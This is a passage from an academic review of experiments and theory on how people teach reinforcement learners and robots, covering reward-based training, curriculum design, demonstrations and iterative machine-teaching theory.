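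People might still remove such cycles once they see a learner exploit them. Ho and colleagues tested this in their last three experiments, each with 180 people, using learners that responded to the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated it as a message about which actions were correct. In tests with simulated teachers, all six could learn the task from a fixed scheme that punished wrong turns and gave a large reward for reaching the house.

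The human trainers taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much less successful at getting the reward-maximising learners into the house, because these learners went back and forth collecting rewards. The trainers did not respond by reducing the rewards for steps along the way. In one experiment they even gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that were best at exploiting them. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

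The same people can be good at judging how well a learner is doing. In an earlier experiment in the series, 37 people trained a scripted dog that improved over several "game days". Their ratings of its ability correlated at 0.95 with its scripted accuracy. Their ratings of its improvement correlated at only 0.44 with the real changes, although *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had reported 0.85 for the same correlation in the same experiment. Judging whether a learner is doing well is apparently easier than working out how it learns. A trainer can therefore adapt to a learner's progress while keeping a wrong mental model of the learner.

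Rewards for correct steps also fell as the scripted dog improved, which diminishing returns would predict, but they did not reach zero. In a longer version, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row. On the next day it walked the six-step loop, and the steps along the path still earned 0.43 on average. If these trainers had been signalling the advantage, a perfect dog would have earned nothing for repeating its usual actions. The experiment had no comparison group whose dog failed to improve, so boredom could also have contributed to the decline.

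In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 791 people to train virtual dogs to walk to a door from any of four tiles in a row. They varied how much the dogs valued future reward (the discount factor). Each dog started on the tile beside the door, so the trainer had to drive it away and then teach it to come back. An ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average, whatever the discount factor. People taught reasonably efficiently, though still short of the ideal, when the dog had a low discount factor and changed quickly in response to feedback. This is consistent with the Fido example, in which a short-sighted learner goes home.

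However, a short-sighted learner can still get stuck repeating the same actions when its trainer praises nearly everything. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a version of TAMER that randomly adds negative feedback so that the robot can break out of these loops. When half the user's feedback was positive, this version did better than the original in a simple grid game. The experiment had only three trials, each with a different level of praise, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. The paper also reports a possible trend of people praising a "cuter" robot more.

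Other research supports the view that people use feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already designed two algorithms that interpret feedback as communication and account for the trainer's strategy, including any use of silence.

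### Displays that keep trainers engaged

If trainers can misjudge a learner, showing them more about it might improve their teaching. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 51 people who could train a Tetris agent online as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen used the ordinary interface. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the rows the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current board was unlike any the agent had received feedback on.

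| | Ordinary interface | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed during training | Baseline | 565% more | 274% more |
| Feedback given | Baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Rows cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts significantly increased total feedback. The group shown the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback but trained the worst agents, and the group shown the performance chart trained the best agents. Neither group's agent performance differed significantly from the ordinary group's (p = 0.24 and p = 0.267).

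Li and colleagues explain this pattern with the management maxim "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart could lower the displayed uncertainty by giving any feedback, useful or not, on an unfamiliar board. They gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with pieces heaped up in the middle, from which the researchers thought the agent could learn little.

The groups also differed in how much feedback they gave per piece, which the totals don't show. Trainers with the performance chart placed 6.65 times as many pieces as those with the ordinary interface but gave only 2.65 times as much feedback, or about 40% as much per piece. Trainers with the uncertainty chart gave about 30% more per piece than the ordinary group. A good agent's games last longer, which may account for some of the extra pieces. Even so, the best-performing group gave the least feedback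 per piece, and Knox and colleagues had also found that more feedback need not accompany more learning. Li and colleagues cite that earlier experiment as evidence that misbehaving agents attract more feedback, but don't mention that the finding came from the subset of successful trainers.

Showing trainers the learner's internal state has had modest effects elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues gave some people a live display of how each possible reward would change the learner, but it helped them only weakly. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) compared feedback about the mismatch between the teacher's mental model and the robot with feedback about the robot's performance. After a first round of positive feedback, 54% of the mismatch group put more effort into teaching, compared with 47% of the performance group.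 By the fifth round, the figures were 29% and 27%.

Changing the kind of signal people give may engage them more than improving the display. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had ten novices rate a simulated agent's actions and ten others tell it what to do next. Those who suggested actions gave more accurate advice, gave more of it per episode and were willing to help for longer. This fits the behaviour of the players in Sophie's Kitchen who tried to use rewards to suggest actions.

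People can also be trained to teach robots better. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance significantly improved people's teaching in one of two tasks, while people who practised without guidance showed no significant change. In the other task, the guided group's errors fell by 70% on one measure and 91% on another, but neither drop was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the measures were less sensitive in that task because several different robot behaviours could earn the same total reward.

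### Short tasks, scripted learners and paid novices

Most of these experiments were short. The sign reversal that MacGlashan and colleagues found comes from one step in the third episode of a small grid task. In the study by Ho and colleagues, trainers of the learning dogs gave at most 100 ratings each. Li and colleagues gave people a week but let them choose how long to train, so those who trained longest may have differed in interest or skill.

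Scripted learners let researchers show everyone the same behaviour, but only the teacher can adapt. Dallas and colleagues point out that the teacher's effort then accumulates without improving the robot. People may not notice that a scripted learner ignores their feedback. All 37 trainers of the improving dog rated it as at least somewhat responsive, although it was following a script. With a live learner, both sides change at once and their effects are hard to separate. The paired agents used by Knox and colleagues are a partial solution, since they learned from their own trainers but misbehaved on someone else's schedule.

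The researchers also chose the goals, such as getting a dog to a house or filling rows in Tetris, so trainers had little reason to reconsider whether they were worth pursuing. These experiments therefore provide evidence about changes in signals and mental models, but almost none about changes in standards.

Nearly all the participants in the dog and Tetris experiments were online workers, students or volunteers with no special skill in training. MacGlashan and colleagues take their three strategies partly from expert animal trainers, who have more practice at withdrawing rewards and at noticing when an animal is exploiting them. An experienced dog trainer might have spotted Fido's pacing after giving him a few biscuits and started rewarding him only at the door.

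## Controlled experiments on demonstrations, task order and visible progress

Unlike a trainer who rewards or punishes, a teacher who shows examples or sets tasks can't wait to see what the learner does. The teacher has to decide what the learner will encounter next, and that decision depends heavily on what the teacher believes the learner already knows.

### How people order examples

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid photos of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then showed the robot photos one at a time and told it each label, using as few photos as they felt necessary.

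If the robot knew each card's position on the ruler and knew that the labels switched at a single point, two cards would be enough to teach it, one from each side of the switch. The usual advice for a curriculum is to start with clear cases and work towards doubtful ones.

No participant started near the point where their labels changed from graspable to not graspable. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. They used about eight cards on average. Fourteen people started with both extremes and moved inwards, and another 14 moved along the ruler from one end. The other three, all from the group that could speak freely, showed only graspable objects and explained to the robot why it could grasp each one. When the researchers asked why people had avoided the doubtful objects at first, most said they wanted to begin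 with clear examples. Khan and colleagues argue that starting with clear examples is sensible if the teacher assumes the robot also notices many irrelevant features.

The robot only turned its gaze towards movement in the room and did not learn or otherwise respond. The experiment therefore shows how people plan to teach before the learner gives them any reason to change their plan. Sorting the cards along a ruler may also have drawn participants' attention to the two ends.

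### Novices who design a curriculum

In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to prepare a virtual dog to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room". Participants chose simpler tasks for the dog from 16 simulated homes, as many as they liked and in any order. A program gave the rewards and punishments, so participants controlled only the curriculum. Each person watched the dog train on their curriculum and then had to revise it at least once. The researchers excluded 15 people who had rushed or submitted minimal work, leaving 80.

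The average curriculum had 3.4 tasks. A dog that had trained on a curriculum needed less feedback to learn the final command than a dog that started with that command. When the program gave feedback without errors, the dog trained on a curriculum also needed less feedback in total, including on the preparatory tasks.

The researchers also tested 800 random curricula. People's curricula prepared the dog better for the final command but took more feedback overall, so they were better than random ones only if the feedback used in preparation matters little. People were best at choosing relevant material. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random ones, and the dog learned faster from curricula of this kind. Peng and colleagues then altered the algorithm so that the dog expected the final command to involve whatever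 its curriculum had covered most. This improved learning from human-designed curricula, but the researchers made the change themselves, after studying the teachers.

These comparisons pooled each person's first and final curricula, so they don't show whether watching the dog learn helped people choose better tasks. The 2020 survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* found very little other work on how people design curricula.

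### Changing the task during training

According to *Autonomous Task Sequencing for Customized Curriculum Design in Reinforcement Learning*, people had built most existing curricula by hand and fixed them in advance, regardless of the learner's progress. In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed curriculum on a simulated agent that had to get over a wall to reach a mat. The agent could jump low walls but had to use a block as a step for the highest ones. A program raised the wall at fixed intervals and kept the task easy for the first 3 million of 5 million training steps. The agent became good at jumping low walls, then failed to adapt when it needed the block.

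The researchers then let people control the difficulty. At each tenth of the training run, a user inspected the agent's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone. One user's agent clearly outperformed an agent that had trained on the full task from the start, while another user's agent ended up level with that baseline. Both users' agents did much better than the agent on the fixed schedule.

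Human control helped more clearly in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Users added and removed obstacles as the agent learned, and it eventually succeeded with five. An agent trained without a curriculum failed when there were more than three. In another task, a four-legged crawler trained under human control reached one or two more targets than one trained without it.

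Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few users, and two runs are too few to tell whether the difference in the wall task came from the users' judgement or from chance in training. The fixed schedule also ignored the agent's progress. A program that raised the wall whenever the agent succeeded reliably would also have moved on from the low walls sooner. Without a comparison to such a program, the results favour adjusting the difficulty to the agent's progress but don't show that a person has to do it.

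Teachers can also adjust how much of a task they teach at once. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had 16 people guide a robot arm by hand to move a carton from a box to a shop shelf. The arm could only lift the carton from above, so it had to put the carton down and grip it from the side before shelving it. Each participant taught the task both as a single movement and in steps of their own choosing, and could repeat the process from scratch up to three times with each method. When teaching in steps, they could let the robot perform the part it had learned, then take over and demonstrate the rest again. One participant liked being able to "save my work".

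Ten people did better with steps, five did better with a single movement, and one did equally well with both. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The average scores also did not differ significantly (p = 0.98). Eight people preferred steps, six preferred a single movement and two liked both, but their preferences did not match their success. Teachers who choose their own method may therefore not choose the one that works best for them.

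### Telling people how to teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, compared human teachers with the most efficient teacher possible, then tried to bring people's teaching closer to that standard. Their robot, Simon, learned simple concepts from pairs of coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and both pieces could be any size.

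Each pair had six features: the colour, shape and size of each piece. Simon considered every rule that required some of these features to have particular values, and dropped the rules that contradicted an example. The best teaching sequence has five examples:

- One house leaves 64 possible rules, because each of the six features may or may not matter.
- Another house that differs in all three irrelevant features leaves 8.
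- Three pairs that are not houses, each with a different relevant feature changed, cut the number to 4, then 2, then 1.

Twenty-four people taught Simon without advice. Almost all began with a house, but only two ever gave an example that ruled out all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the group's negative examples were as informative as possible. Six people taught the exact rule, and they needed almost 11 examples on average.

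In the next experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the same concept without advice, then taught it to recognise an ice cream. Before the second task, the researchers told half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible and explained the best strategy to the other half. The researchers measured how well Simon could classify pairs during the first five examples, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications. The average score was 0.42 without advice, 0.52 for people told to be efficient and 0.72 for people told the strategy, while a perfect teacher would have scored 0.82.

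Telling people to be efficient barely changed the kind of examples they chose, and some stopped too soon. Seven of the ten people who knew the strategy gave good positive examples, but only one taught the concept in five steps. Most understood that a negative example should differ in one relevant feature, but they kept changing the same feature, which gave Simon no new information. Everyone had practised on the house first, which may explain some of the improvement over teaching without advice, but it cannot explain the significant difference between the two instructed groups. Cakmak and Thomaz concluded that people should supply the positive examples and the robot should ask about the rest.

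### A robot that asks for demonstrations

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's requests could also teach people to choose better demonstrations on their own. Participants used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube around an obstacle to a goal.

The researchers' algorithm starts with one complete demonstration and works backwards. The robot first practises from a position close to the goal. Once it succeeds at least 70% of the time, the algorithm moves the starting point further back. The robot also asks the person for demonstrations from other positions of similar difficulty, so the requests go from easy to hard. The researchers compared this with EARLY, an existing method that asks for demonstrations where the robot's predictions of future reward are most uncertain.

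They divided 26 people at random between the two methods. Everyone went through four phases and gave ten successful demonstrations in each:

1. They chose the starting positions themselves.
2. The robot chose the starting positions, and the screen showed where each request had been.
3. They chose the positions again, without guidance.
4. They taught a harder task with a second obstacle, again without guidance.

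In the guided phase, the researchers measured how long people took and how many of their attempts failed. For the other phases, they trained a robot on each person's demonstrations and measured how often it succeeded.

| Median result | Easy-to-hard requests | Uncertainty-based requests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during guidance | 5 | 11 |
| Rise in robot's success rate after guidance | 0.15 | 0 |
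| Robot's success rate after guidance | 0.90 | 0 |
| Robot's success rate on the new task | 0.45 | 0 |

All four differences were significant. People who received easy-to-hard requests also took about 60% less time in the guided phase. Some of this reduction comes from the method itself, because a demonstration that starts near the goal is shorter. The groups did not differ significantly in reported workload, but many participants said the awkward joystick had affected their experience, which may have hidden a difference.

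The difference in success rates overstates how much better one group taught. The researchers trained each robot with the same algorithm that had guided its teacher, so the groups differed in their learning algorithms as well as their demonstrations. In a separate test on the same task, using one expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard algorithm reached 100% success and EARLY only about 40%. A teacher in the EARLY group could therefore have improved a good deal without the robot's success rate rising above zero. Training the same algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would isolate the effect of the teaching. Adding a group that practised without guidance would show how much people improve through practice alone.

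Participants' written accounts of their strategies are better evidence that they learned from the robot. Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group noticed the progression, and seven said they had adopted it when choosing their own demonstrations. In the EARLY group, only one person worked out that the robot was asking about areas where it was unsure. Five said they had changed their strategy, often without knowing why the robot had needed help in those areas.

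### Feedback on the teacher's intentions

A robot can also guide a teacher by showing after each lesson whether it learned what they meant to teach. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* describes an online experiment in which three groups of 50 people taught a virtual robot the concepts needed for a sudoku-like puzzle. In the puzzle, no colour, shape or size may appear twice in a row or column.

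In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and wrote what they intended to teach in at most ten words. The robot could not see the text. It learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they differed, so three blue tokens taught it "blue" and three different colours taught it "unique colours". A language model matched the teacher's words to the list of possible concepts, and a program calculated a mismatch score for the round:

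S = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. A teacher who meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens also scored 1, because the robot learned "small". The score measures whether the lesson went as intended, which is only indirect evidence of the teacher's mental model. The formula also leaves out intended concepts that the robot missed. A teacher who wanted to teach different shapes and colours but conveyed only the colours would score 0, a perfect match, although the researchers' worked example gives 0.5.

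One group received feedback based on the running average of this score. Another learned only whether the last round had taught the robot anything, and the control group received neither. After every fifth round, all three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle.

The average final score was 10.52 out of 13 with mismatch feedback, 9.54 with performance feedback and 8.88 in the control group. Mismatch feedback was clearly better than none (p = 0.0032). Its advantage over performance feedback was only just significant (t = 1.66) in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

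The questionnaire doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that mismatch feedback also improved people's understanding of the robot, which they based mainly on that group teaching it concepts faster. When people rated from 1 to 5 whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, the mismatch group averaged 2.06, the performance group 2.24 and the control group 2.28. The mismatch group was also less sure how its feedback score worked. These people may have taught better because the feedback stopped them from repeating lessons that had succeeded by accident. If so, feedback can change what teachers do without giving them an explanation they could use with another robot.

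### Teachers who adapt to a robot that is not learning

Teachers may also adapt to signs of progress that are unrelated to learning. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) had 59 people with little or no experience of robots demonstrate eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid. The movement itself mattered in four of the actions, such as cleaning a window, while only the final position mattered in the rest, such as hanging up a phone.

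After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole path or moved the object straight to its final position. Participants could then demonstrate the action again as often as they liked. The robot never learned, and it always responded to a given action in the same way. The researchers had told participants only that the robot would try to replicate their movements.

People gave 1.56 demonstrations per action on average when the robot copied their path and 2.64 when it went straight to the end. They gave the most, 2.99, when the movement mattered and the robot ignored it. An earlier analysis by the researchers found that people also simplified their demonstrations after an incorrect attempt by the robot and emphasised the important parts after a partly correct one. These changes might have helped a robot that was learning, but this one was not, and people gave up after a few tries.

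The robot's gaze also changed how people moved, even during their first demonstration of an action. For some participants, the robot watched the object or looked ahead to where it would go. For others, its gaze shifted at random or stayed fixed.

| | Attentive gaze | Random gaze | Fixed gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of demonstration | 0.24 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Average length of demonstration | 8.98 s | 8.89 s | 6.74 s |

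People who saw the attentive gaze demonstrated significantly more slowly and for longer than those who saw the fixed gaze. The attentive-gaze and random-gaze groups did not differ significantly, so the robot may only have needed to look active, without appearing to understand. Khan and colleagues' robot also moved its gaze without learning, but it never attempted the task, so its teachers had no mistakes to correct.

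### When a teacher can see learning happen

Dallas and colleagues propose a scale of coupling, their term for how closely learning follows teaching. Its four main levels differ in how often the robot updates what it knows.

| Coupling | When the robot learns | What the review reports about teachers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | They adapt to cues such as gaze, with no effect on the robot |
| Singular | Once, after all the teaching | They give repetitive demonstrations that cover too few situations |
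| Iterative | At intervals, such as after each attempt | They change strategy as the robot appears to improve |
| Step | Continuously | The review found no true example |

A hybrid mixes levels, as when a robot might adjust its grip continuously but revise its map of a building once a day. The researchers place each study on the scale twice, once for how the robot learned and once for how its learning appeared to the teacher. The robot that Vollmer and colleagues used had no coupling, but its attentive gaze made it look as if it was learning continuously. A teacher can also make the opposite error, not noticing that a robot is learning continuously until its behaviour changes visibly.

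The review also covers an experiment on robots that learned only after the session. One robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was learning during the session. Its teachers cared more about varying their demonstrations than did teachers whose robot stayed still, and their data were more varied. The movement itself may have caused this, regardless of what people believed about the robot's learning.

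Another study tested EARLY and found that people who gave demonstrations at the robot's request repeated themselves less and reported a lower mental workload than people who gave them all in advance. But when Hou and colleagues later used EARLY for comparison, only one of the 13 people it guided understood its requests. Requests can therefore save teachers effort without showing them how the robot learns.

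Dallas and colleagues started with the 195 works in the reference list of the article by Baraka and colleagues and kept 20 that involved a person influencing a robot's behaviour while teaching it. They did not intend a systematic review. They cite three studies for their conclusions about teachers adapting to robots that never learn, and four for those about robots that learn once. Step coupling may be absent from their review because of how they selected the studies. COACH is arguably an example of it, since it updated the TurtleBot's policy as the trainer gave feedback.

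The review's sample is too small and selective to show how common each kind of coupling is, or how much teaching improves with faster updates. Studies with more frequent updates often added other help, such as questions from the robot or extra training data, so the timing may not explain their better results. The sample does support the conclusion that a robot's visible behaviour can change how people teach it even when the robot is not learning. The strongest evidence comes from Vollmer and colleagues, who randomly assigned the gaze conditions and kept the robot from learning in all of them.

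## Theory of machine teaching for a known learner

The teachers in these experiments had to guess how their robots learned, but research on machine teaching usually assumes that the teacher knows. This field studies how a teacher who knows the goal should choose examples so that a given learner reaches it fastest. The teacher is typically a program that has the learner's algorithm and can read its current state. Researchers can therefore work out which facts about a learner matter most, and what happens when the teacher gets one of them wrong.

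### The ideal adaptive teacher

*Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2019) formulates the choice of lessons as a Markov decision process. The state is the learner's current policy, and the action is the task it trains on next. The process ends when the learner performs well enough on the final task. An ideal teacher would minimise the total training time, so it would sometimes set a task that helps only several tasks later. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a teacher could in principle also use the learning algorithm's settings and the optimiser's internal state.

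Solving this problem exactly is very hard because a learner can have a vast number of policies. Narvekar and Stone trained a program to choose tasks for learners in a grid world and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Its curricula brought learners to the required standard at least as fast as existing methods did. However, the program improved by trial and error over many complete training runs, while a person training a robot usually gets only one. Much of the theory therefore concerns rules for choosing just the next example well.

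### Choosing the next example

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, derived such a rule for a learner that uses gradient descent. The learner has a list of parameters, w, and a loss function that measures how wrong its answer to an example is. After each example it takes a step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − ηg

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that example, and η is the step size, also called the learning rate. The teacher knows the target parameters, w\*, and wants the next parameters to be as close to them as possible. Expanding the squared distance gives:

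‖w<sub>t+1</sub> − w\*‖² = ‖w<sub>t</sub> − w\*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w<sub>t</sub> − w\*, g⟩

The teacher can't change the first term on the right, the current distance, so it picks the example that minimises the sum of the other two. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the example's difficulty. It is large when the learner's answer is badly wrong, and the rule penalises it because a large step can carry the learner past the target. They call the inner product ⟨w<sub>t</sub> − w\*, g⟩ the example's usefulness, which is large when the step points from the learner's current parameters towards the target.

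The difficulty term grows with the square of the gradient, while the usefulness term grows linearly. Gradients are usually large early in training, so the teacher starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones as the learner nears the target. Novices also tended to start with clear cases, but difficulty here depends on the learner's current parameters, so an example that is hard at first may be easy later. When Liu and colleagues taught a classifier to distinguish handwritten digits, their program chose easy images first and gradually shifted to difficult ones. In a test on artificial data, a learner that received the teacher's chosen examples in random order learned more slowly, so the order mattered as well as the selection.

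The rule optimises only the next step, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best possible sequence. Mignacco and Mori (2025) note in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* that choosing each step for its immediate benefit doesn't generally give the best final performance. They instead plan all of training at once. For very large networks of a simple kind, they can predict the learner's progress from a few summary quantities, such as how closely its parameters align with the target. They can then calculate the schedule that minimises the final error, which would be infeasible if the calculation included every parameter.

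### Conditions for exponentially fast teaching

Teaching is exponentially fast if each example cuts the remaining error by at least a constant fraction. For instance, if every example halves the error, 10 examples reduce it about a thousandfold and 20 reduce it about a millionfold.

Liu and colleagues prove that this is possible when the teacher can construct its own examples. Suppose the learner's prediction is the inner product of w and the example x, and the teacher builds an example that points along the learner's error, x = γ(w − w\*), where γ is a number of its choice. The gradient is then ℓ′x, where ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction, and the step gives:

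w<sub>t+1</sub> − w\* = (1 − ηγℓ′)(w<sub>t</sub> − w\*)

The error shrinks without overshooting if γℓ′ is above 0 and no more than 1/η. Teaching is exponentially fast if the teacher can always find an example that keeps γℓ′ in this range and γℓ′ never gets arbitrarily close to 0. Several standard loss functions, including squared error, meet this condition.

A teacher with less freedom needs a richer collection of examples. If it can only combine existing examples, the combinations must span the gap between the learner's starting point and the target. If it can only pick one example and rescale it, the collection must also cover enough directions. The theorems on exponential speed do not cover a teacher that picks from a fixed collection without rescaling. Most of the experiments used this setting, and they are the only evidence that teaching is fast in it.

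### What a wrong step size does

A learner with one parameter shows how much these results depend on the teacher's knowledge. Suppose it predicts wx when the right answer is w\*x, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient is (w − w\*)x², so each example multiplies the learner's error by:

1 − ηx²

A teacher who believes the step size is 0.1 will choose an example with x² = 10, because the multiplier on the error is then 0 and one example eliminates the error. The table shows what happens if the learner starts with an error of 4 and the teacher keeps sending that example. The numbers are invented.

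| True step size | Multiplier | Error after one example | Error after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −6 | −13.5 |

If the teacher overestimates the learner's step size, it only slows the learner down, but if it underestimates the step size by enough, every lesson is harmful, even though the teacher knows the target exactly and gives only correct answers. The guarantee therefore depends on the teacher's model of the learner.

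A teacher with a mistaken model of the learner can correct it by watching how the learner's error changes. If the error goes from 4 to −6, the teacher can infer that the multiplier was −1.5 and the step size is 0.25. The next example should then have x² = 4, which brings the error to 0.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, reached a similar conclusion for a different learner, which keeps a score for each hypothesis and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. A wrong belief about the learner's initial scores does limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are within 20% of the true scores, a teacher aiming for a 5% error rate will leave the learner with at most 7.5%. But they prove that, for any given mistake about the learning rate, there are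 tasks on which the learner is still wrong at least half the time.

This learner can't overshoot, but a teacher who overestimates η can stop too soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher believes η is 0.9 when it is really 0.2. After two contradicting examples, the teacher expects a wrong hypothesis to have 1% of its original score, but it still has 64%. Devidze and colleagues found in experiments that stopping too soon was the main reason for failure, and they suggest that the teacher measure the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. Their theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a small mistake makes teaching fail.

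### Teaching by asking questions

A teacher who can't read the learner's parameters can use its answers instead. Liu and colleagues replace the usefulness term with the learner's loss on an example minus the target model's loss on the same example. For the convex loss functions they study, this estimate never exceeds the true usefulness. It worked poorly for one of the three kinds of model they tested, perhaps because it was too far below the true value.

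In a follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018) let the teacher test the learner. The teacher and learner represent the same examples with different features, so the teacher uses the learner's answers to build a "virtual learner" in its own feature space. It then applies the original rule to the virtual learner.

The number of questions the teacher needs depends on how much information each answer gives. If the learner gives a numerical prediction, a teacher with d features needs d questions to recover the learner's state exactly, or 24 questions for the 24 features in the digit experiments. If the learner gives only a yes-or-no label, the number grows roughly with d², the result is approximate, and the teacher must already know the overall size of the learner's parameters. In general the teacher repeats the exam before every lesson, but one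 exam at the start is enough if the two sets of features are related by a rotation.

The teacher can also use exams to work out the step size. It estimates the learner's state, gives the learner one example and estimates the state again, much as in the illustration. This takes only one more exam and one extra example, and teaching remains exponentially fast. The proof doesn't cover the case where the learner gives yes-or-no answers and the examples come from a fixed collection, because the teacher can't then estimate the learner's state accurately enough.

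*Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), describes a teacher that doesn't need to know the learner's step size or loss function. The teacher tracks the learner's predictions and picks the example on which they differ most from the target. The proven upper bound on the number of examples needed is lower for this rule than for random selection. However, the analysis assumes the learner takes small steps, which excludes the overshooting in the table. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) extends this work to models that use attention, a central component of language models.

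Recent work on language model agents also uses exams. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), a teacher model observes a student agent, forms a hypothesis about its limitations and tests it with diagnostic tasks. The teacher then writes advice for the student and keeps only what improves results on similar tasks. The gradient theory doesn't apply because the student's parameters don't change, but filtering the advice this way protects the student when the teacher's hypothesis is wrong.

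### When adapting beats a fixed plan

Adapting to the learner has no value if the teacher can predict everything the learner will do. The learner in the original gradient model follows a deterministic rule, so a teacher who knows its starting point can calculate every later state and plan the whole teaching sequence in advance. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, then look for learners that adaptive teaching does help.

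Some learners always hold a hypothesis consistent with every example so far. Watching such a learner doesn't help the teacher if its preferences among the remaining hypotheses never change. The robot Simon, which dropped every rule that contradicted an example, is similar in that the best five examples are the same whether or not the teacher checks on it. Watching can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis and it sometimes has to break ties between hypotheses. A teacher who sees how the learner broke a tie can respond to that choice instead of following a fixed plan that has to allow for every possible choice.

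An adaptive teacher can need far fewer examples than a fixed plan. In one of their cases, the learner tries to find one or two rectangles on a grid and prefers small changes to its current guess. The ratio of examples needed with a fixed plan to those needed by an adaptive teacher grows at least as fast as n/log n, where n is the number of grid cells inside the learner's first guess.

A teacher also has reason to adapt when the learner changes unpredictably between lessons. Liu and colleagues (2018) model forgetting by adding a random change to the learner's parameters after each step. The teacher can still teach exponentially fast if it keeps testing the learner, but not if it knows only the learner's starting parameters.

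Adapting the examples to the learner also helps when their source knows nothing about the learner. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that learns from worked solutions. In the standard method, an expert supplies a solution to every training problem. In the paper's method, an automatic checker marks the model's answers, and the expert supplies solutions only to the problems the model gets wrong. Each round of training fixes a constant fraction of the remaining mistakes.

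Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% takes ten times as many worked solutions with the standard method, but hardly any more when the learner chooses which problems the expert solves. The learner still needs about ten times as many problems, so the method saves only the expert's time. The result requires that some model of the kind being trained could answer every problem correctly. Because the learner does the choosing, the expert doesn't need a mental model of it.

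These proofs usually assume that the learner reasons perfectly from its examples. If Simon had sometimes kept a rule that an example contradicted, five examples might not have been enough. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops the assumption of perfect reasoning. The teacher must find examples that will probably lead an error-prone learner to an approximately correct answer. The paper analyses how hard such examples are to compute, and compares several teaching models with the behaviour of language models in a small experiment.

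### Ordering demonstrations

When the teacher performs the task instead of labelling examples, the learner's policy gives a natural measure of difficulty. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, define the difficulty of a demonstration ξ for a policy π as one divided by the probability that the policy would choose all the same actions:

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / ∏ π(a|s)

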